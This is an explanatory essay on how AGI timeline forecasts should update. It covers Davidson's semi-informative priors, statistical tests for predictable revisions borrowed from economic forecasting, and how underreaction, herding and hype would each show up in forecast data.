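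Laplace's rule gives an answer. With 64 failed years by the start of 2020, the chance for the next year is 1/66, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20%. But the same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten. Davidson thinks that is absurd for such an ambitious project, and that this early optimism still inflates the forecast decades later. His replacement makes the chance of success in the next trial

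1 / (N + n/v),

where 1/N is the chance of success on the first trial, n is the number of failures so far, and v is a number of "virtual successes" that controls how fast failure lowers the estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) illustrates the effect of v. From a starting chance of 1/100, a hundred failures lower the estimate to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10.

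Davidson's central choice, with a calendar year as one trial, is a first-trial chance of 1/300 and v = 1. Six more quiet years then have these effects:

| | Start of 2020 | Start of 2026, if nothing but failure is known |
|---|---|---|
| Failed years | 64 | 70 |
| Chance of AGI in the next year | 1/364 | 1/370 |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Median date | 2383 | 2395 |

The yearly chance hardly changes, because six more years without AGI tell little to someone who expected it to take centuries. The probability by 2036 falls by more than a third, almost entirely because fewer years remain. The median date moves twelve years later over those six years, as in the Pareto case and for the same reason. A first-trial chance of 1/300 works like 299 extra years of failure before 1956. With v = 10, the median would move later by only a little over one year for each year that passes.

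Trials can be defined by measures other than calendar years. Davidson also uses growth in researcher-years and in the computing power behind the largest AI systems. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power. If each 1% increase in computing power is a trial, a year in which developers scale up tenfold without reaching AGI contains about 231 failures, so a single year without AGI can count heavily against its early arrival. Combining the approaches and giving some weight to AGI being impossible, he estimates a chance of about 8%.

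Davidson deliberately leaves out any evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI, and he lists this among the framework's weaknesses. Someone who has used the systems released since 2020 knows a great deal that his isolated observer doesn't. The framework is still a useful baseline because it shows how much a forecast should change based only on the failure to build AGI so far. Any other change must have come from other evidence.

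### Why silence usually counts as evidence

Unlike Davidson's hypothetical isolated observer, a real forecaster watches for releases and test results and expects some of them to be impressive. A stretch without such news therefore has to move her date later, by conservation of expected evidence.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the next three months will bring a release strong enough to add seven points to her probability of AGI by 2035. Then three months without one should lower it by three points, since 0.3 × 7 equals 0.7 × 3. A calibrated forecaster expects to shorten her timeline when strong systems come out and to lengthen it in between. If she raises her probability after each strong release but otherwise leaves it unchanged, it will rise by about two points a quarter on average, and anyone who knew her habits could predict the rise. This would violate conservation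 of expected evidence, and it is an easy mistake to make because people notice a launch more than a month without one.

A lack of news is informative only to the extent that news might have come. If a company has announced a release for February, the lack of a release in January should barely move an AGI date. The date should move in February if the system is better or worse than people expected.

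Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives an unusually explicit example. It forecasts when AI will be able to fully automate AI research and development, a narrower milestone than AGI. At the start of 2025, the forecast was a 25% chance by the start of 2029 and about 50% by the start of 2033. After OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, those probabilities fell to 15% and 45%.

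By his figures, the length of software task that AI systems could complete had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. But he had thought it quite possible that 2025 would bring a much bigger jump, and it didn't. Steady progress had made him more confident in the trend, which he saw as a reason to raise the 2033 figure, but he judged that the lack of a bigger jump mattered more.

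No-news drift explains only part of the change. A constant hazard probably overstates the chance of full automation in early 2025, but even under that assumption, eight months without it would have lowered his 25% only to about 21%. The rest of the fall to 15% came from what he had learned about the pace of progress, including the absence of the jump. Someone who counted only announcements would have seen a year full of AI news and might have expected his dates to move earlier.

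### What a flat date implies

A forecaster gave a median date of 2050 in 2020 and still gives 2050 in 2026. If her hazard was constant and she had learned only that AGI hadn't arrived, her median should now be 2056. To keep it at 2050, she must have raised her estimate of the hazard by a quarter, from 2.3% to 2.9% a year. Other news over those six years must therefore, on balance, have made her expect AGI sooner than she otherwise would have.

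Even then, some of her forecasts have changed. In 2020, her probability of AGI by the start of 2035 was 29%. Six years without news would have lowered it to 19%, and with the higher hazard it is 23%. A forecaster can therefore truthfully report that her median date hasn't changed and that her probability of AGI by a fixed year has fallen.

If her median had moved to 2035 instead, the chart would show a shortening of 15 years, but the news would have to account for 21. The six-year difference depends on the shape of her distribution in 2020. It would be three years under a uniform distribution and twelve under the Pareto one. If the hazard started low and rose steeply, which seems the most likely shape for someone whose median was 30 years away, the difference would probably be a year or less. For people who began with distant dates, then, no-news drift is small compared with a shortening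 of decades. It matters much more for people whose dates are now close, because a close date usually implies a high present hazard, and their medians can move later by many months in a year without any bad news.

In either case, a forecaster's AGI date should move later when no news arrives, at a rate that depends on their own probability distribution. Any observed shortening should be measured against that later date, so the dates that moved earlier after 2020 moved further than they appear to have.

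## Statistical tests for predictable revisions

A chart of a forecaster's AGI dates can't show whether she is responding to news by the right amount. Economists have developed tests for the same problem in forecasts of inflation and growth. The tests check whether information the forecaster already had predicts her next revision or her final error.

Three of these tests need only the forecasts, so anyone can run them on AGI questions today. The other two also need the outcome, so for now they can be run only on questions that have closed.

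### Tests that need only the forecasts

The simplest test takes the average revision. Suppose a fixed-year probability has gone through n revisions, with mean r̄ and standard deviation s. The test statistic is

t = r̄ / (s / √n).

If a rational forecaster has made many revisions of similar size, the t-statistic for the mean revision falls outside −2 to 2 only about 5% of the time. A value well above 2 for the probability of AGI by 2035 would mean that the forecast had risen more than chance usually explains, whether because of slow updating or a low starting point. A single question provides little evidence for this test, because its revisions add up to the last forecast minus the first. For example, 36 monthly revisions that take a forecast from 20% to 35% have the same mean whatever happened in between.

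Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested whether one revision predicts the next. His method is to take successive forecasts of the same event and fit the line

rₜ = a + λrₜ₋₁ + error,

where rₜ is the latest revision and rₜ₋₁ an earlier one. Nordhaus and Durlauf, in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, had already shown that rational revisions of this kind should fluctuate randomly, which makes λ zero. A positive λ means momentum. If λ is 0.4 and a is zero, a five-point rise leads on average to a further rise of two points. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 of them showed positive correlation.

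The two revisions must not overlap in time. If three-month revisions are calculated every month, the January-to-April and February-to-May revisions share two months of news, so they will have a correlation of about two-thirds even if each month's news is independent of the last. Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014), in *Information Rigidities*, avoided this for growth forecasts by comparing each three-month revision with the one that ended when it began.

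A failed test is also weaker evidence of poor forecasting if the series is a group average. Suppose news arrives that should raise everyone's forecast from 30% to 40%, and each month half of those who haven't yet seen it do so. The average rises to 35%, then 37.5%, then 38.75%. Its revisions are predictable, with a λ of 0.5, even though each forecaster updated correctly as soon as she saw the news. Dovern and colleagues found that λ was about half as large for individual forecasters as for the averages.

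Augenblick and Rabin compare how much a probability moves with how much more certain the forecaster becomes. Belief movement is the sum of the squared revisions,

M = Σ(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²,

and uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty over that period. To see why, take a single step from p to q. Multiplying out the brackets gives

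(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The left-hand side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. On the right, the forecaster already knows 2p − 1, and p − q averages zero because her next probability, q, equals her present one, p, on average. So the left-hand side averages zero at every step, and so does its sum over any number of steps.

The two fair coins from earlier show how this works. An observer is forecasting two heads:

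| Coins | Chance | Forecast | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/4 | 25%, 50%, 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 1/4 | 25%, 50%, 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 1/4 | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 1/4 | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |

In the top row, the rise from 25% to 50% adds 1/16 to the movement, and the rise from 50% to 100% adds 4/16. The average of the four movements is 3/16, which equals the observer's initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75. That uncertainty falls to zero by the end. On a question that is still open, some uncertainty remains, so the researcher compares the movement so far with the fall in uncertainty so far.

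A researcher needs many revisions to run this test. For each one, she subtracts the fall in uncertainty from the movement, then checks whether the average difference is further from zero than chance would explain. She can also divide the average movement by the average fall in uncertainty. That ratio should be close to 1, and a ratio of 1.2 means 20% too much movement. Random errors in the reported forecasts raise the ratio, but only slightly unless the errors are large.

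Too much movement means that the probabilities tend to drift back towards 50%, and too little means that they tend to drift away from it. This can be misleading for AGI forecasts. Suppose a forecaster raises her probability of AGI by 2035 from 20% to 50% in six steps of five points. Her movement is only 0.015, but her uncertainty has risen by 0.09, so her movement is 0.105 too high. If she then goes from 50% to 80% in the same steps, her movement is again 0.015 but her uncertainty falls by 0.09, so her movement is 0.075 too low. The same slow updating would look like overreaction up to 50% and underreaction after it. At 50%, 2p − 1 is zero, so the test can't detect any error in a revision that starts there.

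A forecaster can also pass these tests if she never learns of a result, because her forecasts are still right given the information she has.

### Tests that need the outcome

The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression, which takes its name from the economists Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz, fits the line

outcome = a + b × forecast + error

over many closed questions. Unbiased forecasts give a = 0 and b = 1. If b is 1 but a is above zero, the forecasts were too low across the board. If b is below 1, they were too spread out, so the high ones tended to be too high compared with the low ones. The test uses one forecast per question and ignores how the forecaster arrived at it, so passing it doesn't mean that she updated well along the way.

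Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, a working paper that a journal published in 2015, ran an equivalent check on average US inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010. The forecasts passed. But past inflation, interest rates, oil prices and unemployment each helped to predict the errors, which shouldn't happen if the forecasts had made full use of that information. Coibion and Gorodnichenko are wary of such findings, because a researcher who tries enough variables is bound to find one that works. They preferred to take their predictor from a theory of how forecasters learn, and the theory pointed to the latest revision. Their regression is

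outcome − Fₜ = c + β(Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁) + error,

where Fₜ is the average forecast at time t. It needs two forecasts for each question as well as the outcome. If the forecasters all know everything relevant and use it rationally, β is zero. A positive β means that the average moved in the right direction but not far enough, and a negative one means that it moved too far.

For inflation, β was 1.23 (standard error 0.50). When the average forecast rose by one point, inflation was about 1.23 points above the new forecast, other things being equal, so the forecast had risen less than half as much as it should have.

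As with Nordhaus's test, a positive β doesn't show that any individual made a mistake. Coibion and Gorodnichenko derive one from forecasters who make the best use of limited information, and also from those who know the right answer but dislike revising their forecasts in front of clients. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018) applied the same method to individual and consensus forecasts, and found that individuals typically overreacted while the consensus underreacted. We therefore can't assume that a result for the Metaculus crowd describes the typical Metaculus forecaster.

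This regression is closely related to Nordhaus's. When a question closes, the forecast becomes the outcome, so today's error is the sum of all the revisions still to come. Coibion and Gorodnichenko test whether the latest revision predicts the whole sum, while Nordhaus tests whether it predicts the next revision. Dovern and colleagues treat the two as equivalent and prefer Nordhaus's version because it needs no outcomes. Only that version can be used for AGI forecasts, which have no outcomes yet.

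### How far a belief should move

Augenblick and Rabin's result also implies how much a forecaster should expect her beliefs to move. If she puts AGI by 2035 at 30%, she should expect the squared changes in her probability to add up to 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, by the time the question closes.

*You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, by the AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa, applies the same mathematics to the probability that AI wipes out humanity. Suppose that probability starts at 50% and moves up or down one percentage point at a time until it reaches 0% or 100%. The expected total movement is 0.25 and each step contributes 0.0001, so reaching 0% or 100% takes 2,500 steps on average. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is four or five steps a week. Kwa expected fewer in practice because a few big events would account for part of the total movement. He still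 thought an ideal market price should move by a percentage point in about half of all weeks.

A commenter named Lawrence objected that an average of this kind can be far from what usually happens. Someone who starts at 1% and moves in one-point steps needs 99 steps on average, but half the time her first step takes her to zero and the sequence ends. A few very long sequences account for the high average. The average also depends on the size of the steps. A forecaster who starts at 50% and moves ten points at a time needs only 25 steps on average.

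His best counterexample has no steady flow of evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over the next ten years, with no warning signs. While nothing happens, the probability falls by about a tenth of a percentage point a week. It moves by more than a point only if the catastrophe happens, so the expected number of such moves in ten years is one-half.

Kwa replied that his conclusion doesn't require evidence to arrive evenly. The American stock market, for example, often moves by 1% in a week but has a 10% week only a couple of times a decade. The two agreed that the conclusion holds if occasional ten-point jumps account for less than half of the total variance, and that the example without warning signs almost never describes a forecaster who is paying close attention. Neither thought that people should try to make more one-point changes, because that would lead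 them to fixate on individual news stories.

Kwa seems to be right about AI, where there are results to learn from nearly every week. But his argument depends on how often results arrive, because conservation of expected evidence allows both patterns. The budget is a useful rough check. Another commenter noticed that their probability of catastrophe often moved by five points within one to three weeks. A budget of 0.25 allows 100 moves of that size, or ten a year over a decade, and the commenter concluded that their estimate was moving too much.

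The same check can flag forecasts that move too little. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance should expect her squared revisions to sum to 0.21. If the news comes evenly over nine years, that implies a typical yearly revision of about 15 percentage points. If she changes her forecast by only one point each month, her squared revisions will sum to about a twentieth of the expected total. She may be underreacting, or she may expect most of the movement to come suddenly at the end.

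### Small steps and moving dates

One series is not enough to tell these two cases apart. Augenblick and Rabin prove this with the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. Suppose he starts with a 50% chance of winning and faces the same small risk of a gaffe on each of 100 days. Half the time there is no gaffe, and a perfect forecaster's probability rises from 50% to 100% in steps of less than a point. Her total movement is then about 0.0026, roughly a hundredth of the 0.25 she expected. The other half of the time, a gaffe drops the forecast to zero, and these large falls bring the average movement up to 0.25. With more days and a smaller daily risk, the movement without a gaffe can be as close to zero as one likes, while the chance of no gaffe stays at 50%. So a single series can't be used to reject rationality just because it is smooth, however smooth it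 is.

A single series of forecasts can be enough to reject rationality if it moves too much. Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity that is never negative can be far above its average. Rational forecasts that start at 50% have an expected movement of 0.25, so their movement can reach 5 at most 5% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin prove a tighter limit of about 2.07, but reaching even that would take the equivalent of more than eight swings of 50 points, far more movement than in any plausible series of AGI forecasts.

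A large total change in a forecast can also be evidence of predictable revisions, even if each revision is small. If a forecaster is well calibrated and starts at 20%, her forecast should reach 50% at most 40% of the time, because half of the events that reach 50% should happen, and 0.4 × 50% = 20%. For a climb to be less than 5% likely, her forecast would have to go from, say, 3% to 80%.

Dates are harder to test than probabilities because, as noted earlier, expected values have no built-in scale. Augenblick and Rabin show that the variance supplies one. If a forecaster reports a mean date, then

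expected squared movement = expected reduction in variance.

Suppose a forecaster's mean date for AGI is 2060, with a standard deviation of 15 years. Her variance is 225, so she should expect her squared moves to total 225 by the time AGI arrives. She then moves her date four years earlier five times, ending at 2040. Each move adds 16, for a total of 80, which is well below 225. If she had gone from 2060 to 2040 in one move, the total would have been 400. That is above 225, but Markov's inequality only limits the probability of a total of 400 or more to at most 225/400, or 56%. To get the bound down to 5%, the total would have to reach 4,500, equivalent to a single move of about 67 years.

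So this test can't reject either forecaster. By its measure, the single jump is more unusual than the small steps, but critics of AGI forecasts complain about the small steps.

Knowing how her uncertainty changed would help a little. If the standard deviation fell from 15 years to 12 over the five moves, the variance fell by 81, which nearly matches her movement of 80. If it stayed at 15, she moved by 80 without becoming any more certain. One forecaster could do this through bad luck, but the same pattern in many forecasters responding to different news would be evidence of a problem. But few people who publish AGI dates include a standard deviation, and most give medians, to which the result doesn't apply.

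### Counting moves in the same direction

Most published forecasts are medians, and counting only the directions of their revisions, not the sizes, can make the evidence for predictable drift look stronger than it is. If moves towards earlier and later AGI were equally likely, nine or more out of ten revisions would be towards earlier AGI only about 1% of the time. Nine such moves out of ten would therefore look like strong evidence of predictable drift, but the 1% figure depends on both directions being equally likely.

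But rises and falls needn't be equally likely. The rational forecaster from earlier who allows for a stall has a 90% chance of a two-point rise at each revision and a 10% chance of an 18-point fall. She will have nine or more rises in ten revisions 74% of the time, so this test would usually wrongly classify her as irrational.

Averaging the revisions is safer in principle because it accounts for their size, but it fails in the same way when there are few of them. This forecaster has a 35% chance of ten rises in a row, in which case the average is two points with no variation and the t statistic is infinite. Augenblick and Rabin point out that their own test has the same weakness. After a long series of tiny moves, it can reject a perfect forecaster with arbitrarily high confidence because the rare large fall that would count in her favor hasn't happened yet.

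This skew is common in real forecasts. Dovern and colleagues found that downward revisions to growth forecasts were rarer but larger than upward ones, because recessions are sudden and recoveries are gradual. AGI forecasts may be skewed in either direction, depending on whether the forecaster is watching for a breakthrough or a stall.

### Too little independent news

Augenblick and Rabin used simulations to measure how often these tests detect a flawed forecaster. Their simulated forecasters start near 50% and receive up to 100 signals on each question, each signal being right 75% of the time. One kind of forecaster slightly underreacts to every signal. Another updates correctly but starts at 60% instead of the correct 50%. The table gives the share of simulations in which each test rejected rationality at the 5% level. A test with no power to detect these flaws would reject it about 5%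 of the time.

| Test | Slight underreaction: 10, 30 and 100 questions | Wrong starting point: 10, 30 and 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean revision | 9%, 8%, 8% | 11%, 20%, 52% |
| Revision on the previous revision | 8%, 8%, 14% | 7%, 6%, 6% |
| Movement against fall in uncertainty | 13%, 25%, 63% | 5%, 5%, 6% |

Even with 100 questions, the best test for each flaw misses it between a third and half of the time, and no single test is good at finding both. The mean revision is the better test for whether AGI forecasters started with dates that were too late, and movement is the better test for whether they respond too weakly to news. Passing the test for one flaw is almost no evidence that forecasters lack the other.

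These simulations assumed a separate, independent question for each series. AGI forecasts have nothing like that, since they all respond to the same model releases. If the revisions of n forecasters have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they tell a researcher about as much about the average revision as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters would. Fifty forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 count as about two. Statisticians can widen their margins of error to allow for shared news, and both Dovern and colleagues and Augenblick and Rabin do so, but this can't create information that the data don't hold. Augenblick and Rabin advise against using their main test unless total movement across all the series is at least 3. A question that starts at 30% generates 0.21 on average over its whole life, so reaching 3 takes about 15 such questions, followed until they close.

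A longer record would also help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4 between successive revisions, a researcher needs about 47 pairs that don't overlap, which would take about twelve years of quarterly revisions or nearly fifty years of annual surveys. Recording the forecast every day would add data points but hardly any new information about AGI.

The usual formulas can also be badly wrong. Revisions get smaller as a probability approaches 0% or 100%, but an ordinary correlation test assumes that their typical size stays the same. When Augenblick and Rabin ran one on 100 series from perfect forecasters, it wrongly rejected rationality 67% of the time. Versions that allow for this change in size mostly avoid the problem.

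Choosing the period after seeing the forecasts can invalidate an otherwise careful test. People became interested in the drift of AGI forecasts after 2020 because the forecasts had been moving to earlier dates, so a test that starts in 2020 for that reason is biased toward finding drift. If revisions are independent and equally likely to go up or down, five revisions chosen in advance will all go the same way one time in 16, but a series of twenty has a 46% chance of containing a run of five or more in the same direction.

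Even a sound estimate from one period may not apply to the next. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that US forecasters responded to news increasingly fully through the 1970s, when the economy was volatile, and less fully again after about 1984. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, a blog post on joint work with the economist Roman Frydman, examines inflation forecasts from 1970 to 2021 and concludes that forecasters did not make the same systematic errors throughout.

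The best protection against cherry-picking is to choose the series, period and test before looking at the data. It is too late to do that for the early 2020s. But Yudkowsky complained about predictable updating in May 2022, so the revisions since then are a fairer test of his claim than the ones that prompted it.

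## How underreaction, herding and hype differ in the data

A test can show that AGI forecasts drift predictably without showing why. Forecasters may underreact to news, follow one another, or get caught up in hype, and any of these could have moved forecast dates earlier for several years after 2020. We can help distinguish them by checking how the dates change later and in months without news, and whether individuals move differently from the group.

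In each example below, news in 2020 moves the warranted date, the one a perfect forecaster would give on all the evidence, from 2050 to 2035. The examples ignore no-news drift, so the warranted date then stays at 2035.

### Underreaction

In the simplest model of underreaction, each year a forecaster closes a fixed share of the gap between her forecast and the date the evidence supports. If she starts at 2050, the evidence supports 2035, and the share is 30%, her next three forecasts are 2045.5, 2042.4 and 2040.1. Each revision is 0.7 times the size of the last, and after five years her forecast is still two and a half years too late.

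Nobody should expect a real series to be this smooth, because fresh news keeps arriving. If rₜ is this year's revision and wₜ is this year's change in the warranted date, the model gives

rₜ = 0.7rₜ₋₁ + 0.3wₜ.

When wₜ is unpredictable, all that remains of the smooth curve is momentum.

The underreaction model applies in both directions, so forecasters should also take years to absorb disappointing news. If a forecaster moves earlier in small steps but moves later in one big step when a new system disappoints, slowness alone doesn't explain her forecasts. A return to later dates without bad news would also count against underreaction, because slowness alone can't take her past the warranted date. A lack of momentum across many questions would count against it too.

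Drift is easier to notice when forecasts adjust slowly. Coibion and Gorodnichenko's estimate implies that the average inflation forecast closes about 45% of the gap each quarter, or 91% in a year. At that speed, the AGI date would fall from 2050 to about 2036 in the first year, and the remaining drift would be hard to notice. A rate of 30% a year is much slower, at only about 8.5% a quarter.

If AGI forecasters are about as slow to update as inflation forecasters, underreaction can't spread the effect of one shock over five years, and the forecast dates would need new shocks to keep moving. AGI forecasters may well be slower, since they don't find out every few months how wrong they were. But Coibion and Gorodnichenko also found that sluggishness declined during recessions and was slight after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which no forecaster could miss. By analogy, AGI forecasts should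 be least sluggish after the most conspicuous AI releases.

Individual forecasters can also update slowly without producing momentum. *Lumpy Forecasts* (Baley and Turen, 2025) found that professional inflation forecasters often leave a forecast unchanged for a while and then revise it a lot. An AGI forecaster who gives 2050 for four years and then switches to 2035 may have been badly out of date, but her record shows only one revision. The paper also questions the usual assumption that a stated forecast matches the forecaster's belief. She may change her mind long before she publishes a new date.

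### Herding

A forecaster herds when she moves towards other people's forecasts by more than the information in those forecasts justifies. In the usual model, her published forecast is a weighted average of her own estimate and the consensus.

Herding alone narrows the spread of forecasts but doesn't move their average. If three forecasters at 2030, 2040 and 2050 each move halfway to the average, they end up at 2035, 2040 and 2045, and the average is still 2040. The average drifts only if some forecaster first moves for a reason other than herding.

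Suppose ten forecasters all start by predicting AGI in 2050. Three study the news, move to 2035 and stay there, which lowers the published average to 2045.5. The other seven look only at the published average and move halfway towards it each year. Over the next three years the average falls to 2043.9, 2042.6 and 2041.4.

This looks much like underreaction and has the same first step. But the followers will end up wherever the leaders went, whether or not the leaders were right. If the leaders had misread the news and the warranted date had stayed at 2050, the average would have followed the same path. The gap between the two groups also shrinks from 15 years to about nine, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

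Learning from others can be rational. If three well-informed people move their forecasts to 2035, that is evidence, and someone who hasn't studied the question should probably move towards them, but only once, and by an amount that depends on how much she thinks they know. When the average falls again the next year, a rational learner recognises that other followers are catching up and stays put, whereas a herder treats the second fall as further evidence. The sign of herding is therefore convergence that continues well after everyone has seen who moved and why. Narrowing alone is weak evidence of herding, because people who read the same facts also tend to converge.

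In economic surveys, forecasters who were above the consensus tend to revise down and those below it tend to revise up. Bordalo and colleagues cite this as a possible sign of herding, but it could also be rational learning, or people correcting random errors in their previous forecasts. Herding makes individuals respond too weakly to their own information, whereas Bordalo and colleagues mostly found that they respond too strongly, even after allowing for each forecaster's earlier distance from the consensus.

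A better test is to compare how different forecasters move after a shock. *Expectation Formation Following Large Unexpected Shocks* (Sheng, 2018) matched individual economic forecasts with natural disasters in 54 countries. After a disaster, attentive forecasters tended to move away from the previous consensus, while inattentive ones tended to move towards it. The consensus seems to attract mostly people who aren't following events closely. If AGI forecasts drift because of herding, forecasters who update often should move first after a major AI release, and those who update only occasionally should follow.

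Metaculus offers another way to test for herding, because it hides the crowd's forecast when a question first opens so that the first few predictions don't bias later ones. If forecasts bunch together as soon as the crowd's number appears, with no news that day, people are responding to the number, though they might be learning from it rationally. Herding becomes much less plausible if forecasts don't bunch, or if people who can't see the consensus move just as far as people who can.

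### Hype

Hype is collective overreaction to exciting news. In Bordalo and colleagues' model, people put too much weight on outcomes that recent news has made more likely, so they revise their forecasts by (1 + θ) times the warranted amount. If θ is 0.4, the 15-year shift becomes 21 years and the forecast becomes 2029. Bordalo and colleagues' estimates of θ for economic forecasts average about 0.5, which would make the forecast 2027.5.

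In the basic model, the mistake affects only one forecast. The next starts again from the rational forecast, so the dates run 2050, 2029, 2035, with an immediate reversal and no momentum. But what most people call hype builds for a while before it fades. A more typical path would be 2050, 2043, 2036, 2031, 2029, 2031, 2033, 2035. Neighbouring revisions in this path mostly have the same sign, while revisions four years apart have opposite signs, so the data would show momentum at short lags and reversal at long ones.

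Excitement could build this way because it spreads from person to person, or because people overreact to several years of news together. Bordalo and colleagues cite earlier work on listed American companies in which a three-year window fitted best. They note that a longer window lets the model produce some persistence in forecast errors as well as overreaction.

Until this path turns, it looks the same as underreaction on a chart. It passes the warranted date in the third year, but only someone who already knows that date could tell. The clearest evidence is the return to later dates, which must be faster than no-news drift and happen without enough bad news to justify it. In the example, dates move later by two years per calendar year, twice the rate for a constant hazard.

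The case for hype would be weaker if forecast dates stayed early long after the excitement had faded, or if events arrived at least as early as the forecasts implied.

Financial forecasts show that whole groups can overreact. When analysts on average raise their forecasts of a company's long-term earnings growth, the company tends to disappoint later, according to research cited in *Overreaction and Diagnostic Expectations in Macroeconomics*, by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer. The paper argues that overreaction can account for booms and busts in share prices, credit and investment. The time horizon seems to matter, since analysts underreact when they forecast earnings only a year ahead. Similarly, individual forecasters tend to overreact on long-term interest rates and underreact on short-term ones. Forecasts that put AGI decades away are more like the long-term cases, which is some reason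 to take hype seriously as an explanation, though forecasts of bond yields are a poor stand-in for forecasts of a technology that doesn't exist yet.

### Why a group can be slower than its members

The average forecast can underreact even when individual forecasters overreact. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that average forecasts were sluggish, while Bordalo and colleagues found overreaction among individuals. Both used the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of about 40 anonymous American forecasters. Bordalo and colleagues added the Blue Chip survey, which names its participants, and studied 22 series in all. The average forecast underreacted in 17 of them, and individuals overreacted in 14. For nominal GDP, when the average forecast of growth rose by one point, growth came in about 0.56 points above the new average. When an individual raised her forecast by one point,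 growth came in about 0.22 points below her new forecast.

Both results can hold because each forecaster sees only part of the evidence. Suppose each AGI forecaster forms her own impression of how far the 2020 news should move the date. These impressions average 15 years, which is correct, but they are so scattered that each forecaster should move her date by only 20% of her own impression. Everyone overreacts by half, moving by 30% instead.

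A forecaster whose impression is 25 years should move five years earlier, to 2045. She moves 7.5 years, to 2042.5, and over many questions such moves are on average 2.5 years too large. Across the group, the random parts of the impressions cancel out, leaving an average impression of 15 years. The average forecast therefore moves by 4.5 years, to 2045.5, when the combined evidence warrants 2035. Although every member has overreacted, the group has covered 30% of the distance, the same as in the underreaction example.

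This depends on the impressions being noisy. If they were reliable enough to justify a weight of 80%, the same overreaction would move the average by 18 years, to 2032, and the group would overshoot too. Bordalo and colleagues prove that the average forecast also becomes less sluggish, and may even overreact, when everyone can see more of the news. They suggest this is why average forecasts of long-term interest rates are not very sluggish, since everyone can see market prices.

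AGI forecasters get much of their news from the same public releases and test results. On this account, their average forecast should adjust fairly quickly, and it should overshoot if individuals tend to overreact. But people who see the same release disagree widely about what it means for AGI. This disagreement could make their impressions vary as much as private information would, and it's hard to say whether it has a larger effect than the shared news.

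Economists also disagree about whether individuals overreact. *How often do forecasters change their minds?* (Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues, 2014) found momentum in both average and individual growth forecasts from 36 countries. The coefficients clustered around 0.5 to 0.6 for averages and 0.2 for individuals. Fuhrer, using the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a European equivalent and a survey of American consumers, found that individuals significantly underreact.

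Part of the difference may come from the methods. Random errors in reported forecasts can look like overreaction. A forecast that is accidentally too high makes the upward revision look larger, and the outcome then falls short of the forecast. Bordalo and colleagues reran their tests in a way that avoids this problem and still found overreaction. Persistent optimists and pessimists in a survey create the opposite bias when researchers pool everyone's forecasts. Optimists keep receiving bad news and revising down, but their forecasts remain too high, which looks like underreaction.

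Whether the typical forecaster overreacts is therefore unsettled, at least for economic forecasts. The evidence is much stronger that average forecasts adjust more slowly than the individual forecasts in them. Dovern and colleagues calculate that the averages behave as if people updated every six months, while individual forecasts imply an update about every two months.

### A run of surprises, or a faster trend

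A perfect forecaster could also have given the dates 2050, 2045.5, 2042.4 and 2040.1 if the news in each of the three years was better than anyone had reason to expect.

A subtler rival explanation is that forecasters were gradually learning how fast AI progresses. For example, a forecaster in 2020 might think AGI is 30 units of progress away and expect one unit a year, so she forecasts 2050. The true rate is two units a year. She measures each year's progress accurately, but she knows a single year may be unusual, so she gives her original estimate of the rate as much weight as four years of data.

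After one year her estimated rate is (4 × 1 + 2)/5, or 1.2 units a year. With 28 units left, her date is 2044.3. Over the next two years it moves to 2041.5 and then 2039.8. This is very close to the underreaction path, but she updated correctly. Her initial estimate was wrong, which is not a fault if it was reasonable in 2020.

The one-sided errors in interest-rate forecasts may be an example of underreaction. Bordalo and colleagues found that average forecasts of ten-year government bond rates were about half a percentage point too high, which they attribute to forecasters adjusting only partly to a long decline in rates.

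One way to tell learning from underreaction is to check whether the forecaster's errors in predicting the next year's progress shrink. In the first year she expects one unit of progress and gets two, so she is off by one. By the fifth year she expects 1.5 and is off by half a unit. If someone claims to be learning the trend but misses by as much in the fifth year as in the first, either she isn't learning or the trend keeps accelerating. This test is useful because many short-term AI forecasts, unlike those for AGI, have already resolved. Learning could also move forecasts in the other direction. If the true rate had been half a unit a year, her date would have moved later each year, just as predictably in hindsight.

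### Old forecasts in the crowd's median

A crowd's date can also lag because it includes old forecasts. On Metaculus, a forecast stands until its owner changes or withdraws it. Many people make one prediction and never return, so an ordinary median could stay out of date for years even if everyone still paying attention had updated.

Metaculus deals with this by giving recent forecasts more weight. It ranks the active forecasts from the oldest, number 1, to the newest, and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to

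e^√n.

The crowd's forecast is the median under these weights. On a question with 300 forecasters, the newest 22 or so hold half the total weight, and with 100 forecasters, the newest 12 do.

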